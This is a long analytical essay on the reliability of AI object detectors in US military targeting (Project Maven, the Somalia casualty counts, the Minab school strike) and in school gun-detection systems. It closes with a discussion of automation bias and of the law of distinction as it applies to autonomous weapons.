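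### People the analysts had missed

The detectors also had successes. During a live raid, one of them marked a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Manson told Hendrix that this convinced some of Maven's staff who had doubted the software would ever work.

The Economist's review describes another case, in which American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. A detector that fast could give a commander time to call off a strike.

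Both are single cases, and neither comes with a count of false positives. Speed alone is weak evidence of a good detector, because a program that marked every bush and rock as a person would also have found the shepherd at once. The first detectors in Somalia did mark far too much.

According to figures published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. Maven's developers had earlier struggled to compare their software with people because they had no baseline for human performance. They also considered the comparison unfair. Manson told The Wire China that they wanted the software to scan areas too large for any person and pass what it found to a person to check.

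The test figures partly support that way of working. Out of 100 objects, the software would miss 40 and the analysts 16. If their misses were independent, only about six objects would escape both. The real number is probably higher, since distant or half-hidden objects are hard for both. The analysts would also have to look at all the footage themselves, which is the work Maven was supposed to spare them.

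### From Afghanistan to the Philippines and Ukraine

Detectors that succeeded about 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, according to The Economist's review. People were now walking in front of thick green jungle instead of across dusty yellow ground. Manson gave The Wire China a similar figure, 30% or lower, and said the objects were different too.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, US staff in Germany began using Maven to find Russian equipment. The detectors had trouble recognising tanks and other objects in the snow. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so staff couldn't use them to check whether an attack had succeeded. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

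The team collected new satellite pictures, including some of the long column of Russian vehicles on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the detectors. Some of this happened overnight, Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The scores began to recover. The team also narrowed more than 1,500 models down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. On the busiest day of 2022, the Americans passed 267 possible targets to the Ukrainians.

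Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until 2021, would probably see this as support for one of his most disputed decisions. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book, describes how he pushed to use barely tested systems in active wars, arguing that this was the only way to improve them and to teach soldiers how to use them. Pictures from the battlefield are the best remedy for a distribution shift, but they become available only after the fighting has started. Manson points out that a military relying on AI for speed would need working detectors in the first days of a war.

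Retraining did not remove the false positives. Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to The Economist's review. In a search area of 10 by 10 kilometres, that is 1,000 false positives. If the area held 50 enemy vehicles, fewer than 5% of the software's 1,050 detections would be right even if it found all of them. An analyst would have to reject about 20 detections for every real vehicle.

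### What the drop does and does not reveal

The drop from 70% to 30% is a clear case of distribution shift, but it does not show which feature the detectors relied on. They may have used a shortcut, such as the contrast between an object and pale, bare ground. But jungle can also hide parts of an object, and a vehicle missing from the training pictures is hard to recognise against any background.

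These causes can occur together, as they did with camera traps and radar pictures, where hiding the surroundings recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Classifiers for aerial pictures also depend heavily on texture, so the change in ground is a plausible cause of Maven's lost accuracy, though those experiments did not test detectors.

To separate the causes, the team would have had to show its detectors the same vehicles against both desert and jungle, or mask the background and test them again. Manson's interviews include no mention of such a test. The recovery in Ukraine doesn't separate the causes either, because new pictures of tanks in snow would both weaken a reliance on desert ground and teach the detectors what Russian tanks look like. Reliance on scenery is an unlikely explanation in the case of the tanks without turrets, though, because the tanks themselves had changed.

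All these percentages are old. The Afghan figure must come from before the US withdrawal in 2021, the low Ukrainian scores are from 2022, and the comparison with analysts is at least two years old. Manson's 2026 interviews include no newer overall figure, although the software has spread widely since then. Every US combatant command now uses the Maven Smart System, and a Pentagon official told Croxton (*Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026) that it had replaced six to ten older data-analysis systems.

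The most recent evidence about detection concerns ships. In 2023 the military began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese vessels, and it later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a detector that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China in June 2026 that accuracy was still well below what anyone would want. On a drone boat with a single camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens can make the detector lose track of a ship. Manson told Bateman that attempts to put automatic target recognition on drones had not succeeded either.

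Some officials accept more risk of error at sea than in a city, on the grounds that a missed shot at sea hits water instead of civilians. That argument holds for missed shots but is weaker when a detector mistakes a fishing boat for a warship, unless civilian vessels have already left the area.

### Missiles seen from above

The US Air Force had a similar problem with a different experimental system. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of it to Defense One, which reported it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile, which its sensor viewed at a slant. It then had to find several missiles viewed by a different sensor from almost directly above, and its accuracy on this second task was about 25%.

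The program nevertheless gave its answers a confidence of 90%. "It was confidently wrong," Simpson said, in a remark that Military Times also quotes.

Suppose the program makes 100 detections, each with 90% confidence. An operator who trusted that figure would expect about 90 real missiles and 10 errors. At 25% accuracy, there would be 25 real missiles and 75 errors. Discarding every detection below 80% confidence would not remove any of the errors.

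This calculation assumes that "accuracy" means the share of detections that were right. If Simpson meant the share of missiles that the program found, it missed three out of four, and the number of false positives is unknown. Under either reading, the program's confidence did not indicate how well it performed.

The change between the two tests, which Defense One called a "subtle tweak", was large for a program that works from pixels, because a missile has a different outline and shadow from the side than from above. The sensor and the number of missiles also changed, so the test does not isolate the effect of the angle. Shaya's radar networks did show an effect of angle when the number of training pictures stayed the same.

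Sensor operators normally know where their sensor is pointing. A simple comparison with the angles in the training data, like the one Shaya proposes for radar, could therefore have warned the operators in this test when the program's confidence did not.

### A vehicle in Barisha

Better recognition would not have prevented every mistake attributed to Maven. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was aimed at the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack.

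The vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two of them, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were killed. The third, Barakat, lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

On this account, the detector correctly found a vehicle that people had missed, just as it had found the person in the bushes. The commander needed to know who was inside the vehicle and what they were doing, but even a perfectly accurate detector would only have labeled it a vehicle.

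The label can also support opposite decisions. Detecting the shepherd was valuable because his presence was a reason to hold fire, while in Barisha a detection led to an attack. In both cases the software correctly found the kind of object it was looking for, and people had to decide what its presence meant.

Maven's part in the attack became public more than six years later, in Manson's book. It is still unclear what else the commander saw or heard between the detection and the order, so the detection alone may not have caused the strike. Even so, the case shows why a detector's accuracy on vehicles is a poor measure of how well it protects civilians.

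A later case is harder to assess. In February 2024, US aircraft struck targets in Iraq, and Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that computer vision had helped identify threats. Airwars, a British group that monitors harm from airstrikes, reports that the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), by Airwars and The Independent, identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Moore's statement is not enough to establish what the software detected where al-Rawi died, or whether the software misread an image, people misjudged a correct detection, or neither happened.

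### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Single strikes cannot show whether detectors make war more or less dangerous for civilians overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a version of the same investigation on Airwars' website, addresses this question by comparing the two years before Maven's introduction in Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. The counts below come from Airwars, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

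| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

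The rise in the share of harmful strikes could also be due to chance. About nine of the earlier strikes, or one in seven, were harmful, compared with about 31 of the later ones, or one in five. The difference is roughly six percentage points, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 points, assuming the strikes were independent.

Other changes came at almost the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The government loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes or more deaths per strike, even without the software.

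Manson's account of the first months is a further reason for doubt. If the analysts in Somalia stopped using the detectors because they were so distracting, Maven can't have had much influence on the strikes of that period, for better or worse. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so outsiders can't compare strikes with and without it.

The death counts are disputed. By early 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, The Intercept (2020) reported. The command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. Airwars' figures are minimums based on reports of harm, and a change in how thoroughly people reported strikes could affect the comparison.

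Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a narrower claim than the article's headline might suggest. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven increased harm. According to Bot Mutiny, when Palantir was asked about the findings, it replied that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. Bot Mutiny's summary mentions no data from the company to support this.

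People who worked on Maven have made stronger claims. During the US withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, a drone strike that did not involve Maven killed ten civilians. One team member wrote that the victims would still be alive if resistance at Google, which left the project after staff protests, had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Another told Manson that software would never have fired on friendly forces in a 2011 incident, because it would have recognised patterns that people missed.

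The shepherd case makes such a benefit plausible, at least when the danger is that nobody notices a person. But neither team member could point to a test on the pictures from the incident. A Google engineer who had opposed the project complained that people always say AI will save lives without specifying how. Kraus thinks this goes too far, since software can spot civilians whom people overlook, but agrees the net effect on civilian deaths is unclear. Faster targeting could also lead commanders to order more strikes.

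### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian authorities have given death tolls from 155 to more than 175, most of them students and teachers. An initial US inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, but the Pentagon had not published a final conclusion when Hudson wrote about the case in July 2026.

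The Maven Smart System played a large part in the campaign. Officials told reporters that it helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Much of the early coverage was about whether Claude, the Anthropic language model that the platform used, had selected the school. The technology historian Kevin Baker argues in *Kill Chain*, on the newsletter Artificial Bureaucracy, that this was the wrong question.

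Reporting so far points to faulty records. The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base, but it was listed online as a school and its playgrounds were visible in satellite pictures. The Decoder, summarising an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, reports that target databases were ageing and that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school. None of this suggests that a detector misclassified the playground as a military installation. A building with known coordinates can stay on a target list for years without any software analysing a current picture of it.

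The same kind of error happened long before Maven, in 1999, when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because a map mislabeled the building. The embassy had moved, and not every map was up to date. Manson told The Verge that someone was worried and tried to check by phone, but could not reach the right person in time.

Speed is the main link between Maven and errors of this kind. An official at the US agency for satellite intelligence told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. GZERO Media (2026) reports that one army targeter described approving the software's suggestions with a quick "accept, accept, accept", often with little information about why it had flagged them. Baker thinks that people failed to update a database, and others had built a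 system fast enough to make that failure deadly. An article in Lawfare likewise blames the military's process for selecting targets rather than the use of AI in it.

Software might help with outdated records. According to The Decoder, some targeting specialists hope to use it to check target lists against public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person for review. This could have flagged a school that was listed online, but it would not have helped the men in Barisha, because maps don't show who is in a passing vehicle.

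## Gun detectors in schools, and the people who check the alarms

Armed forces seldom publish the pictures behind a mistaken detection, or say who checked them. Some American schools use object detectors for a related task, finding armed people in security video. When those detectors fail, parents complain, police release body-camera footage and state officials investigate. By May 2026, about a quarter of US school districts used AI camera monitoring to look for weapons or fights, according to a survey cited in SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*

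### A bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, waiting with friends for a ride home after football practice. He had been eating Doritos. The school system's detector, Omnilert, which searches video from ordinary security cameras for objects that look like firearms, raised an alarm. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed Allen, searched him and found only the empty bag.

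Several people had looked at the pictures by then. Omnilert's own monitoring staff went first. They passed the alert on because the image "closely resembled a gun being held", a company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner. The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) covers the next 19 minutes:

- At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert issued the alert.
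- By 7:06, two of the school system's safety officials and a police department representative had reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
- At 7:23, the first officer arrived, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

The principal was supposed to receive alerts for information only. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings in November 2025. Fifteen people had received the notification, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened the alert from a text message, paused the video to enlarge it, and noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation.

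The report recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. Investigators couldn't confirm that principals had attended the original training, because nobody supplied attendance records. The school system accepted the recommendations.

Allen and three friends sued the company, school officials and the police in November 2026. They allege that officers forced all four to their knees and handcuffed them, and that the officers had not seen the cancellation (complaint summarised in Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*).

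### What the detector reacted to

Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it, and said that the object still looked like a gun to most people. Police showed Allen the picture, and he told Griffin (2025), "It looked like a bag of chips." The company has not released the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge for themselves what the object looks like.

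The inspector general gave a somewhat different explanation, reporting that the system had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip and held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, the inspector general also mentioned the object's reflective properties.

These explanations are compatible, but they describe the scene, not how the model classified it. To find out which feature triggered the alarm, investigators would have to rerun the detector with the bag covered, the hand moved or the lighting changed, much as Belloni and colleagues blacked out parts of radar pictures. Accounts of the investigation mention no such test, so the feature remains unknown.

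The same gap affects the finding on race. Allen is Black, and his family suspected that his race had played a part. The inspector general found no bias because, according to the Banner's summary, the software looks at objects and does not consider race or gender. But image classifiers often use features that nobody intended, so a description of what the software is for can't settle the question. Comparing false positives among students with different skin tones would provide much stronger evidence. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called for help if the boys had been white, which no test of the software could answer.

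### A clarinet held like a rifle

On 9 December 2025, a detector from another company, ZeroEyes, caused a lockdown at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The alert described a man in camouflage holding a suspected weapon "in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). An officer searched classrooms and couldn't find him. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) reports that when officers reviewed the security video, they saw that the suspected weapon was a clarinet held by a student.

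People had checked this alarm too. Reason's *Brickbat* (2025) says that human reviewers confirmed the potential threat before the police were alerted.

At least three cues suggested a gun: the camouflage clothing, the pose and the long, thin object. The published accounts don't establish which of them the detector used. It could have mistaken the clarinet's outline for a rifle's, which would be an ordinary confusion between similar shapes. Or it could have relied on a link between camouflage and guns in its training pictures, which would be a shortcut.

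A person checking the alarm would immediately reject a cloud labelled as a school bus, or an empty corridor flagged because of some trace left by the camera. A false alarm caused by a clarinet held like a rifle is harder to recognize, because the cues that can mislead a detector can also mislead a person. Human review is therefore least reliable when the image resembles the target.

More context can help people check an alarm. At Kenwood, the school system's safety staff received a short video with the still image, and they rejected an alarm that Omnilert's reviewers had approved. However, the video did not prevent the principal from reporting the alarm.

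### How often the alarms are right

The best independent figures come from the inspector general's investigation. Between November 2023 and November 2025, Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the school system required a call to the police. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects would reach the school system, and fewer than four would require a call to the police.

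The students conclude in their lawsuit that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that the figures don't show this, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A detector that flags a realistic toy gun has done roughly what its makers intended, even if no police officer is needed. False positives probably make up a large share of the forwarded alerts, but the published figures don't show how large.

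The software may raise few alarms for the number of cameras it monitors. The Banner reports that staff received "thousands" of alerts. If that means 2,000, the lowest number that fits, the software flagged about 50,000 objects in two years. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so each camera produced about five flags on average in that time. Guns are so rare in schools that nearly all of a detector's alarms can be false even if it seldom raises one.

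The lawsuit also alleges that the software gave the Kenwood alert a 90% probability of showing a firearm. If that is true and other alerts had similar probabilities, a principal who took those numbers at face value would have badly overestimated the danger.

Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same product, and its head of school security, Jason Stoddard, told Griffin that there had been no false positives. But Stoddard also described sending principals pictures of flagged students, some of whom had been playing with toy weapons. He therefore seems to have meant that no false alarm had led to a police response like the one at Kenwood. He credited the practice of sending alerts only to trained security staff. That is plausible, although Charles County also has fewer students and so probably fewer alerts.

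There is less evidence of successful detections. Baltimore County councilman Julian Jones said officials had shared examples in which Omnilert "helped prevent bad outcomes", but the joint statement gives no number and describes none of them. SecurityInfoWatch reports that detection systems in Nashville's schools had found at least six guns by March 2026. The article does not name the product or say that it uses camera images, so those guns can't be counted as successes for image recognition.

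Detectors also miss guns. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, a 16-year-old student, at Antioch High School in Nashville. The school was using Omnilert, which did not identify the handgun. Investigators attributed this to the camera's position relative to the gunman, not to a fault in the model. An injured student has since sued, alleging that the company did not adequately disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting and distance. The cause makes little difference to a school, because a detector that works only from favourable angles will miss some guns however good its model is.

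No one can calculate what share of guns such systems detect, because no one knows how many they miss. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) surveyed all 24 of the state's school districts, four of which used AI to analyse video. It calls alerts for non-weapons "not uncommon" but gives no count. It also found no definitive research showing that weapon detection systems of any kind reduce incidents.

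### Does a person catch the machine's mistakes?

The Maryland study describes human verification as essential, and security specialists mostly agree. Guy Bliesner, a school safety analyst for the state of Idaho, told SecurityInfoWatch that relying on AI alone is like relying on a fire alarm, which sometimes goes off for no reason even when it isn't broken. On this view, Omnilert's system worked at Kenwood, and the mistake was made by the people who handled its alert. The company and the school system also said the technology had worked as intended.

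Some evidence supports this view. Reviewers removed 96% of the flagged objects, and the safety staff at Kenwood canceled the alarm in two minutes. But in both Kenwood and Oviedo, the first people to check the picture approved it. They may simply have seen something that looked like a gun, but the software had already flagged it as one, and experiments indicate that this can change what people decide.

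Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants imagined operating an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of pictures, each with a symbol that marked the people in it as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot, either physically present or on a screen, then agreed or disagreed with them. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire.

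The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed with participants, they reversed their judgement in most cases, including decisions to kill. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. Random advice contains no information about the picture, so following it could only move their accuracy towards chance. Participants also felt more confident when the robot agreed with them.

The robot's physical presence made no difference. Making it more humanlike had a modest effect, and participants who thought it more intelligent deferred to it more. Participants had committed to an answer before they heard the robot's, so asking reviewers to judge a picture first may not be enough to keep their judgement independent.

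The task also made people unusually likely to defer. Participants had to remember a symbol they had glimpsed, and looking harder at the second picture would not have helped them remember it. But a reviewer of a school alarm can enlarge the image or watch the video. The results are therefore better evidence about people who are unsure and can't check than about people who have a clear picture.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, also published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn studied who is most likely to defer to advice. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task. Some participants received advice attributed to a human analyst and others received advice attributed to an AI system. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how competent the adviser was said to be, then checked whether people switched their answers.

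People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's advice, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Willingness to follow the AI also depended on how difficult the task was, how much people trusted AI in general and how the adviser's competence was described.

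A short introduction to a detector might therefore lead users to trust it more without helping them notice its errors. This is a conjecture, because Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew and did not train them, and people who know a lot about AI may also differ from others in many other ways.

Neither experiment can provide an error rate for soldiers. Trained operators know what vehicles and weapons look like, can ask for another sensor or a second opinion, and are accountable for a real attack. They may also have seen their software fail. The analysts in Somalia who stopped using Maven's early detectors did not trust them too much. A detector that is usually right also deserves more weight than a robot that guesses, so some of the deference that was a mistake in the experiment would be sensible in practice.

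Other differences could make soldiers rely on the machine more than participants in an experiment do. A soldier who hesitates may put others in danger, which participants don't have to worry about. The army targeter who described approving suggestions with "accept, accept, accept" was a professional and was working through far more of them than any participant did. Training soldiers to recognise tanks also doesn't teach them when a particular model is likely to be wrong.

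The experiments show that a person's approval is not automatically an independent check. An armed force could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by mixing known false detections into their ordinary work and counting how many they approve. If these included both errors that are obvious to people, such as clouds labelled as vehicles, and less obvious ones, such as tools held like rifles, the test would also show whether reviewers catch only the obvious ones.

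## Telling a combatant from a civilian

Whether it is lawful to attack a person depends on who they are and what they are doing, and the answer can change within seconds. A picture shows only some of the relevant facts, so correctly detecting a rifle is not enough to establish that attacking the person holding it is lawful.

### What the law protects and what a picture shows

Much of the law is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires each side to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct its operations only against military objectives. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts this principle as binding.

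Wood (2026) explains in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the principle allows a commander to attack a military objective knowing that civilians will die, if the commander has taken all feasible precautions and the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders may not target civilians or use weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective.

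In a war between regular armies, a uniform is strong visible evidence that someone is a combatant, but military medics and chaplains may also wear one, and the law protects them. Civilian clothing is weaker evidence that someone is a civilian, because irregular fighters may have no uniform. The law then requires them to carry their weapons openly during an attack, and beforehand when the enemy can see them, but in a collapsed state many civilians also carry weapons. Vehicles can be just as ambiguous. Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles to move supplies, wounded soldiers and assault troops.

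Additional Protocol II, which covers civil wars, protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Someone who fires on soldiers is a lawful target while doing so, whether or not they belong to an armed group. Wood lists other acts that can count as direct participation and are much harder to recognise than firing a gun, such as keeping watch for fighters, directing mortar fire by phone or carrying supplies to a combat unit. A person directing mortars by phone from a roof looks the same as one calling a relative.

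Article 41 protects people who are hors de combat, or out of the fight, because they are prisoners, have clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or are too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The article covers anyone whom an attacker *should* recognise as out of the fight, so the lack of a category for surrender in a weapon's software is no excuse.

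A white flag or raised hands are visible at close range, though a network that makes little use of how parts are arranged may miss the raised hands. Wounds are harder to judge, because a person lying still may be unconscious or taking aim, and even a severely wounded soldier is still in the fight if he or she keeps shooting.

Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. If a classifier has only the categories "combatant" and "civilian", its confidence score is the only sign of doubt. Developers could program a weapon not to fire when confidence is below a threshold, but the treaty doesn't specify one, and confidence can be badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions, as it was for the US Air Force's missile detector.

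### Cues that go with fighting

Someone has to label pictures of people as combatants or civilians before a classifier can be trained on them. Unless the labellers know from other records who the people were, they have to guess from weapons, clothing, age and sex, and the classifier learns to reproduce their guesses. A held-out test would use labels from the same source, so a model that flagged every armed young man could score very well even though nobody had checked who was a combatant.

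Correct labels would not remove the problem. If nearly all the combatants in the training pictures are men of fighting age, then sex and age help predict the label, as water did for the waterbirds. Most of the civilians wrongly flagged would then be men of that age, and the overall error rate would not show this. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 49 of 980 civilians, or 5%. If 245 of the civilians are men of fighting age and they account for 45 of the errors, the error rate is 18% for them and about 0.5% for the other civilians. The detector would also tend to miss combatants who are women.

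The roboticist Noel Sharkey, a long-standing opponent of autonomous weapons, describes one such error in *The impact of gender and race bias in AI*, on a Red Cross blog that does not speak for the organisation. A network learned to recognise shoes from people's drawings, but few people had drawn high heels, and the network classified them as "not shoes". Sharkey argues that in war nobody would know which minorities a weapon had wrongly learned to target, because there is rarely clear information about who died and whether they were lawful targets.

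Sharkey also wrote that there was no general way to find out which features a network uses. Researchers have since built searches that find some of them. But a search that can misclassify a common background as part of the object might also classify being male as part of what makes someone a combatant.

### A thousand people, twenty of them combatants

Even a detector with low error rates can flag more civilians than combatants if combatants are rare. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, 20 of whom are combatants, and a detector finds 90% of the combatants but wrongly flags 5% of the civilians. It flags 18 combatants and 49 civilians, so nearly three-quarters of the people it flags are civilians.

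The usual measure of accuracy doesn't show this. The detector classifies 94.9% of the people in the town correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would get about 98% right.

If the detector is used where many people carry long tools, its false-positive rate might rise to 20%. The second row of the table shows the result, assuming it still finds 90% of the combatants. The third row shows the original detector on a front line, where 900 of the 1,000 people are soldiers.

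| Setting | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged people who are combatants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town, 5% of civilians wrongly flagged | 18 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 27% |
| New town, 20% wrongly flagged | 18 of 20 | 196 of 980 | 8% |
| Front line, 5% wrongly flagged | 810 of 900 | 5 of 100 | 99% |

The same detector is wrong about most of the people it flags in the first town but right about nearly all of those it flags on the front line. Its error rates alone are therefore not enough to determine whether a particular use of it would be lawful.

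In the first town, a flagged person has a 73% chance of being a civilian, so a flag alone cannot remove the doubt that Article 50(1) refers to. For nine out of ten flagged people to be combatants, the detector could wrongly flag only two of the 980 civilians, or about 0.2%.

One remedy would be to attack only when a second detector agrees. If the second had the same error rates and its errors were independent, both would flag about 16 combatants and two or three civilians. But if both detectors mistake long tools for rifles, the second will flag the same 49 civilians as the first. Networks trained on similar pictures often make the same errors, as tests on the hand-picked photographs in ImageNet-A showed.

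### The case against machines that target people

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of war, published its position on such weapons in 2021. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) summarise it in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target and on where, for how long and on what scale forces may use them. It also recommends that people supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off.

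Its legal argument is that protecting civilians and people hors de combat takes "difficult and highly contextual" judgements about conduct, intent and causes, and that a person has to make them about the particular attack. This kind of judgement is needed for the person on the roof with the phone, and for the vehicle in Barisha, which Maven detected correctly but which was carrying farm labourers.

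In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller set out three further objections from Sharkey's academic work. Sensors may show that something is a human being but little more. The law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. And telling combatants from civilians requires common sense that a computer may not be able to calculate.

The objection about sensors is weaker now, since current models can often name a person's clothing, the objects they carry and their pose. A classifier that learns from examples also doesn't need a definition in code, but the people who label the pictures then face the same difficulty. The objection about common sense is harder to dismiss. Models have become much better at reasoning in words, but in 2026 leading vision-language models still gave the usual number of parts when asked to count those of an altered object.

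Other arguments don't depend on error rates. Amoroso and colleagues list the concerns that a machine's decision to kill is an affront to the victim's dignity, and that nobody may be clearly responsible when the machine gets it wrong. The argument from dignity would apply even to a machine that never mistook a civilian for a combatant. According to Trabucco and Heller, many supporters of a ban consider the ethical case stronger because better technology could remove the legal objection.

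### Why Wood thinks the critics misread the law

Wood argues that critics hold the weapons to a standard that is not in the law. A bomb cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and nobody requires it to. The rule of distinction applies to attacks, so the duty falls on the people who choose the weapon, the place and the time. A weapon that would be unlawful to use in a market may be lawful to use against ships at sea.

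Wood also thinks critics misdescribe the weapons. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers guns that have defended ships against missiles for decades, and missiles that home in on radar signals. Most autonomous weapons now in use or under development are meant to destroy equipment. The ICRC would regulate such weapons and not ban them all, so its position on them is closer to Wood's than it seems from the debate. The two disagree mainly about weapons that target people.

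Wood describes the core of distinction in wars between regular armies as "a rather straightforward exercise in object recognition", such as deciding whether something is a tank. Maven's trouble with tanks in snow suggests that this can be difficult in practice. Wood acknowledges that some anti-tank weapons may attack farm or construction machinery, and holds that commanders must consider this before using them.

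The law on surrender supports Wood's case. Soldiers have to express the intention to surrender clearly, so a machine only needs to recognise a few established signals, and Wood reports that some existing weapons can already do so. What an attacker should recognise also depends on the information reasonably available. An infantryman in a trench can hear an enemy scream and the pilot of a fast jet cannot, so the law does not require the same judgement of both.

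Wood accepts that in civil wars, where fighters may look like everyone else, neither people nor machines can reliably tell fighters from civilians when nobody is fighting. Attackers must then often hold their fire until someone takes a direct part in hostilities. A machine could follow this rule by attacking only people who are aiming weapons at soldiers or civilians. It would not attack lookouts or people carrying supplies, because their part in the fighting is too hard to establish. This fits Article 50(1) well, but the machine must still recognise a weapon and tell where it is pointing. A gun detector and its human reviewers have both mistaken a clarinet held like a rifle for a gun.

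Wood considers an enemy command centre in a city, where five to ten civilians usually work. Its military value is so great that up to 20 civilian deaths would not be excessive. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small autonomous drone would enter, recognise the soldiers by their uniforms and shoot them. The commander knows in advance that the drone would also shoot three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols.

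Wood argues that using the drone is lawful, and that the commander may even be obliged to use it, since the law requires the means of attack that does least harm to civilians. One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, while the drone picks the cleaner out and shoots. Wood replies that only people can carry out an attack in the legal sense. A machine executes a process, as a guided missile does, and the commander is attacking the building.

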